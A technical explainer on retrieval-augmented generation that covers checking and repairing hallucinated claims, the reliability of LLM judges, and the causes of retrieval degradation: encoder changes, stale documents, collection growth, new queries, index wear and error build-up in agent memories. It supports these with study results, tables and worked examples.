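A program can also check an answer after the model has written it. The simplest check measures how similar the answer's embedding is to those of the retrieved passages. Shen (2026) found in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that checks of this kind were only slightly better than chance. They can miss an invented detail in a sentence that otherwise follows the source closely. One GPT-4 answer about cleaning a keyboard contained such a detail and still got the highest possible score.

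A finer check divides the answer into separate claims. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) applied such a check to 916 answers that a detector had flagged as faulty. A language model estimated whether the source supported each claim, and the study compared three kinds of automatic repair for the claims that seemed unsupported. One answer said of a woman, "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source mentioned only the possible prison term.

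- Deletion removed the whole claim, including the part that was true.
- Substitution inserted the source's own words, "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison."
- Rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

The check flagged 86% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unsupported, but the annotators had marked only 40% of the claims it flagged. As a result, the program edited 83.5% of the answers in which the annotators had found no errors. Some substitutions made no sense, such as replacing a claim about a restaurant's ambience with a sentence about its menu.

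Three language models then judged the results. The table gives the share of answers in which each judge found at least one unsupported statement. The last column covers only the 176 answers that the annotators had found clean, before any repair.

| Judge | Before repair | Deletion | Substitution | Rewriting | Clean answers before repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% | 74.4% |
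| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% | 78.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

Rewriting cut judged hallucination by 28.4, 20.9 or 1.5 points, depending on the judge. All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, with deletion first, but deletion kept only 64.3% of the text, compared with 80.1% for rewriting. Nobody measured whether the repaired answers were still useful.

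The last column shows why the sizes differ so much. Gemma flagged nearly every answer, good or bad. If a perfect repair had made all 916 answers as sound as the clean ones, Gemma's rate would have fallen only from 99.2% to 97.7%, so this judge could hardly detect an improvement.

By the same reasoning, a perfect repair should have lowered the other two judges' rates by 19 points for Qwen and 13 for Llama. Rewriting was far from perfect, yet it lowered them by 28 and 21, so some of the measured improvement must have another source. The annotators may have missed errors in the clean answers. Shorter answers probably also gave the judges less to flag, since one flag was enough to count an answer as faulty.

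An automatic score is therefore better evidence of which method works best than of how much it helps, and even the ranking can favour methods that give the shortest answers. Before relying on a judge, researchers should test it on answers in which people found no errors. The judges here were old, but newer ones also need checking. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) found that the results from both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges changed with the wording of the prompt.

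## How does a retrieval memory degrade over time?

A retrieval memory can get worse even if nobody touches a single stored passage. Its embeddings are useful only while they match the encoder that reads the questions, the questions people ask and the facts of the day. Engineers call a loss of this match embedding drift. They use "drift" loosely, for at least five different problems:

- a developer replaces the encoder
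- stored documents go out of date
- people start asking different questions
- the collection grows
- insertions and deletions wear down the index

AI agents that write to their own memory can also fill it with their mistakes.

### A new encoder can't read old embeddings

The cat, kitten and bank sentences from the earlier cosine similarity example show what goes wrong. Suppose a new encoder rotates every old vector a quarter-turn clockwise, so that (x, y) becomes (y, −x). The cat moves from (4, 3) to (3, −4), the kitten from (3, 4) to (4, −3), and the bank from (12, −5) to (−5, −12). Rotating a whole embedding space changes none of the similarities within it, so the new encoder is exactly as good as the old one. But a query encoded by the new encoder can't be meaningfully compared with documents encoded by the old one. The table gives cosine similarities to the query "A kitten is napping".

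| Stored sentence | Old query, old store | New query, new store | New query, old store |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The cat is asleep" | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| "The bank is shut" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.97 |

The mixed search puts the bank first. Even the old embedding of the query sentence itself would score 0.

Two encoders' embeddings can differ by a rotation because training constrains only the similarities between texts. Real encoders also give the same pairs of texts different similarity scores, and many produce embeddings of different lengths, so undoing a rotation usually isn't enough to make their embeddings compatible.

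The safe remedy is to re-encode every document with the new encoder, build a second index and switch to it. Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, estimates that this takes three to six weeks of GPU time for a billion items. To postpone that work, Vejendla encodes a sample of about 20,000 documents with both encoders and learns a map from the new space to the old one. The system then uses this map to convert each new query before searching the old index. In the toy example, the right map is a quarter-turn anticlockwise, which restores every score.

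In Vejendla's tests on text, a learned rotation kept 95% to 97% of the recall that full re-encoding would give, and a small neural network kept 98% to 99%. When the old encoder was of a much older and simpler kind, the network kept only 71.5%. Vejendla also reports that new queries kept 59% to 72% of the recall with no map between the encoders, which is puzzling because the old encoder produces 384 numbers per text and the new one produces 768.

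Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, got much worse results from the same kinds of map. This is what they measured for one upgrade, from the encoder MiniLM to bge-base, on a million web passages:

| Method | Recall@10 |
|---|---|
| Keep the old encoder and index | 0.834 |
| Convert new queries with a learned rotation, search the old index | 0.412 |
| Let the old index pick 50 candidates, rank them with the new encoder | 0.878 |
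| Re-encode everything | 0.881 |

The rotation reached 47% of the new encoder's recall and the best of five kinds of map reached 64%, whereas leaving the system unchanged would have given 95%.

The two studies used different encoders and measured different things. Vejendla used documents as queries and counted the new encoder's nearest neighbours as the right answers. Zhao and colleagues used real questions with passages that people had judged relevant. Their test is closer to what users need, and it allows a comparison with keeping the old encoder. On 14 of 15 pairs of encoders, every map did worse than the old encoder. The exception was an upgrade between two sizes of Qwen3 Embedding, where the best map gained 0.004.

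Letting the old index pick candidates worked far better, but the new encoder has to embed each candidate that it hasn't seen before. If m queries each bring up K candidates from N documents, the expected share of the collection that this re-encodes is at most

1 − (1 − K/N)^m

For a million documents, 50 candidates and 6,980 queries, the limit is 29.5%. The measured share was lower, at 25% to 27%, because some documents come up for many queries. The extra encoding also delayed answers by 31 to 187 milliseconds for 50 documents on one GPU. The old index can't be switched off until every document has a new embedding, so these methods only spread the work over time.

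Backward-compatible training tackles the problem earlier, while the new encoder is being trained. Developers add a term to the loss function that keeps the new embeddings close to the old ones, or at least easy to convert. Vejendla argues that this could make the new encoder worse at its main task, but didn't measure this effect.

An index is most at risk partway through an upgrade, when it holds embeddings from both the old and new models. Vejendla simulated a store that re-encoded 5% of its items every hour. Retraining a map between the two sets of embeddings every hour kept recall above 95% of the target for a day, while with a map trained only at the start, it fell to about 83%.

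### Documents that were true when written

An outdated passage keeps the same embedding because its text hasn't changed, so it still matches the same question. As discussed earlier, it is hard to rank old and new versions of a fact by similarity, and a store accumulates more old versions as it ages.

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) built a store of 219,463 documents from successive monthly copies of Wikipedia. A word-matching search put a current document in the top five for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. Lowering the scores of older documents reduced the outdated figure to 50%, but it also reduced the current figure to 70%.

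They also measured how outdated passages affect answers. Given one current passage and two others that were merely on the same subject, Llama 3.1 70B answered 93.0% of questions correctly and 4.3% wrongly. When an outdated passage replaced one of those two, it answered 81.1% correctly and 14.1% wrongly, even though the prompt gave the date of every passage and told the model to prefer the newest information. The order of the passages also mattered. Llama got 88.4% right with the newest passage first and 73.5% with the oldest first, while the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B got 41.4% right with the newest first and 63.9% with the oldest first. Both models are old, but the result suggests that a passage order that works for one system may not work for another.

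*Stale-Document Poisoning* studied official advice that had since been reversed, such as routine beta-blockers after certain heart attacks. Among questions that a model answered correctly on its own, one outdated document overturned 30% of the answers for a Llama model and 37% for a Qwen model. Telling the models to follow the document raised the figures to 66% and 75%. In another test, a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5, a strong model, had got right.

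Dates alone did little to stop models from relying on obsolete advice. The researchers showed models the same old document twice, changing only the supposed date of the question so that the advice was valid the first time and obsolete the second, and the answers hardly changed. When a table gave the date the advice stopped applying, the two largest models switched correctly in all 50 cases. A store should therefore record when a passage stops being valid as well as when it was written. The publication date can't replace this, because an older rule can outlast a newer one.

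Before a stored passage can be updated, someone has to notice that its source has changed. Ouyang and colleagues compared each article with its previous copy, sentence by sentence, and trained a small model to separate changes of fact from rewording. The model was right 96.8% of the time. An operator could use the same method to flag stored passages whose sources have changed, but it won't catch sources that are themselves out of date.

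### More documents, more accidental matches

Each document added to the store has a small chance of landing closer to a question than the right document does. Suppose that chance is one in a million for a particular question. In a store of a million documents, one wrong document will on average outrank the right one, which does no harm if the model reads the top ten. With ten million documents, the right one has slightly less than an even chance of staying in the top ten. With 100 million, it has almost no chance.

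According to Xu and colleagues, Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych found in 2020 that growth in a collection hurts embedding search more than word matching, especially when embeddings are short. Newer encoders still lose accuracy as collections grow. Xu and colleagues tested collections of up to 201 million web pages, *FormBench* (2026) used patents on chemical formulations, and *As We May Search* (2026) measured smaller collections. The last two use nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the results.

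| Test and method | Growth | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, embedding search | 2 million to 201 million | Right page first | 47.0% | 24.8% |
| Xu and colleagues, addresses written by a model | 2 million to 201 million | Right page first | 64.2% | 59.6% |
| *FormBench*, OpenAI-3-large | 23,000 to 749,000 | nDCG@10 | 0.497 | 0.235 |
| *FormBench*, fine-tuned Qwen3 | 23,000 to 749,000 | nDCG@10 | 0.746 | 0.512 |
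| *As We May Search*, embedding search | 1,000 to 100,000 | nDCG@10 | 0.990 | 0.910 |

Degradation clearly depends on more than the number of documents. Scores on patents fell much further than those in *As We May Search*, although the collection in that paper grew by a larger factor. Formulation patents resemble one another closely, so the encoder can easily confuse each new one with the right passage. Fine-tuning reduced the drop in scores, probably because it taught the encoder to distinguish near misses from the right passage.

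Tests on small pools of passages make retrieval look better than it will be in use. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) started with pools of ten passages, where recall@10 is always perfect because all ten are returned. With 2,489 passages, recall@10 was 0.55, and the share of questions for which the right passage ranked first fell from 69% to 27%.

Search scores can overstate the harm from a growing collection if the new documents are unlabelled. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) enlarged a collection of 100,000 documents tenfold by adding general web pages. Embedding search scored worse, but nobody had labelled the new pages, so a useful one counted as a mistake. Answer accuracy is a fairer test, and it fell too, for example from 10.4% to 7.1% with one embedding model. BM25's search scores rose, perhaps because a larger collection gives better estimates of how rare each word is.

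### Questions the encoder never met

Retrieval can get worse when people start using words that were not in the encoder's training data. An encoder trained in 2019 saw no examples linking "covid" to "coronavirus", and a new product name adopted by staff can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. The store may contain the right passage with a good embedding, but the search can miss it because the question's embedding is too far away.

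Xu and colleagues trained their system on clicks up to August 2026 and tested it on September's searches for particular pages. About a third of the clicks came from queries that weren't in the training data. On a sample of the traffic, the system put the right page first 11.5% of the time for new queries, compared with about 60% overall.

Some of that gap arises because new queries tend to lead to obscure pages. For new queries about pages with many past queries, the figure was still only 30.9%, and embedding search reached 17.2%. These tests are demanding because only one page counts as right and it has to come first. A system that passes ten passages to a language model would be less affected. The model may also help by rephrasing the query, provided it knows the new term.

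### Wear in the index

An index can get worse at finding the nearest embeddings even when nothing is wrong with the encoder, documents or questions. How this happens depends on the type of index.

A cluster index sets its centres using the documents it holds when it is built. In the earlier example of ten million embeddings in 10,000 equal clusters, suppose a company adds a million documents about a new product that all fall evenly into 20 clusters. Each of those clusters now holds about 51,000 embeddings instead of 1,000, so searching ten of them takes 510,000 comparisons instead of 10,000. Searches about the new product become slow, or miss most of the relevant documents if the program stops after a fixed number of comparisons.

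In a graph index, deletion is the harder case, because searches may reach other documents through the deleted one. Many programs only mark the document as deleted and leave its links in place. If half of the documents are marked, a list of 100 candidates may contain only about 50 that the program can return. Removing the links instead can leave searches unable to reach some of the remaining documents.

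An operator can measure the degradation by running a sample of queries through both the index and an exact search, and tracking neighbour recall. *RAGPerf* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a test program that mixes queries with insertions, updates and deletions, so developers can look for the problem before users encounter it. Rebuilding the index fixes the degradation without any new embeddings. *As We May Search* recommends keeping the embeddings on disk so that a rebuild takes seconds for collections of up to a million documents.

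### Memories that agents write themselves

Many AI agents store a record of each finished task and retrieve it later when they work on a similar one. If a record contains a mistake, the agent may repeat it and then store the result as another example. Search makes this more likely because it retrieves the flawed record when the agent is working on a similar task.

A simple model shows how far this can go. Suppose an agent makes a fresh mistake on 10% of tasks, and also repeats any mistake in the record it retrieves 90% of the time. If e is the share of records with mistakes, the next round's share is

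0.9e + (1 − 0.9e) × 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.81e

The error rate settles at 0.1/0.19, or about 53%. If a filter removes 80% of faulty records before they are stored, it settles at about 12%.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of choosing what to store. Three agents each started with a small memory and worked through more than a thousand tasks. The table shows the share of tasks done correctly.

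| What the agent stores | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| What a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Only correct results | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that stored every new memory did worse than agents that stored none. Using a language model to judge which memories to store helped a great deal with medical records, but on driving the agent still did worse than with no new memories. The method in the last row requires the correct answers, which an agent seldom has in real use. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards.

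More recent work finds the same pattern. *Hippo* (2026) reports that several memory systems helped agents at first, but as the memories filled up, the agents did worse than they did with no memory. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that broad lessons did more damage than specific ones, and that errors built up when an agent kept a lesson only because it would have helped on the task it came from.

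Lessons are riskier than plain records because the agent has to guess how far they apply. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested this with three language models on simulated household, shopping and science tasks. Averaged over all nine combinations, success rates were:

| Memory | Success |
|---|---|
| None (the ReAct baseline) | 40.6% |
| Records of past attempts | 53.5% |
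| Rules inferred from the records | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Records, with temporary advice written for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |

All four kinds of memory helped on average, but adding stored rules to the records made the records less useful. Deleting a bad rule doesn't fully remove its effect, because the records still include actions the agent took based on that rule, and the agent may infer the same rule from them again. Discarding advice after each task prevents only its direct influence on later tasks, since the records still reflect it.

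Correct memories can also become harmful when they go out of date. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents with outdated experience. They succeeded 46% of the time after doing the earlier task themselves, and 88% when given a hand-written history that included checking the stored result. Without the checking step, the hand-written history led to success only 58% of the time. The agents copied the checking habit, checking their first change in 84% of runs with the full hand-written history and 30% with their own.

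The same loop can run through a shared collection. If a search program collects documents written by language models, something one model made up can later be retrieved as a source by another. A retriever that favored the style of machine-written text would speed this up. People can also plant passages to steer answers. Storing the source of each passage helps in all of these cases, because an operator can then trace and remove whatever depends on a bad passage.

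### Finding the cause

A falling share of right answers doesn't reveal which of the five problems is responsible, and the repairs are different. Rebuilding an index does nothing for outdated facts, and re-encoding a million unchanged documents with the same encoder only reproduces the same vectors. A few comparisons can separate the causes:

| Comparison | What a growing gap suggests |
|---|---|
| Stored embeddings against fresh ones of the same texts | The encoder or its settings changed |
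| Results from the index against exact search | The index is wearing out |
| Old test questions on today's collection against a saved early copy | Growth is adding false matches |
| This month's questions against last year's | Queries have shifted |
| Stored passages against their current sources | Documents are out of date |

The first comparison should come before the others because an unnoticed encoder change makes most of them unreliable. It also takes the least work, since only a few dozen texts need re-encoding. If the encoder hasn't changed, their similarity to the stored versions should be almost exactly 1.

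The comparisons that involve relevance need people to judge which passages answer which questions, and small samples can mislead. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, 250 judged questions were enough to decide whether an upgrade was worthwhile when the encoders' recall differed by at least 0.021, but even 2,000 didn't give a stable plan for two pairs of encoders close to the decision threshold. Measurements on a million passages also didn't reliably predict results on the full 8.8 million, so a team that tests an upgrade on a sample should repeat the test on the index that users will search.
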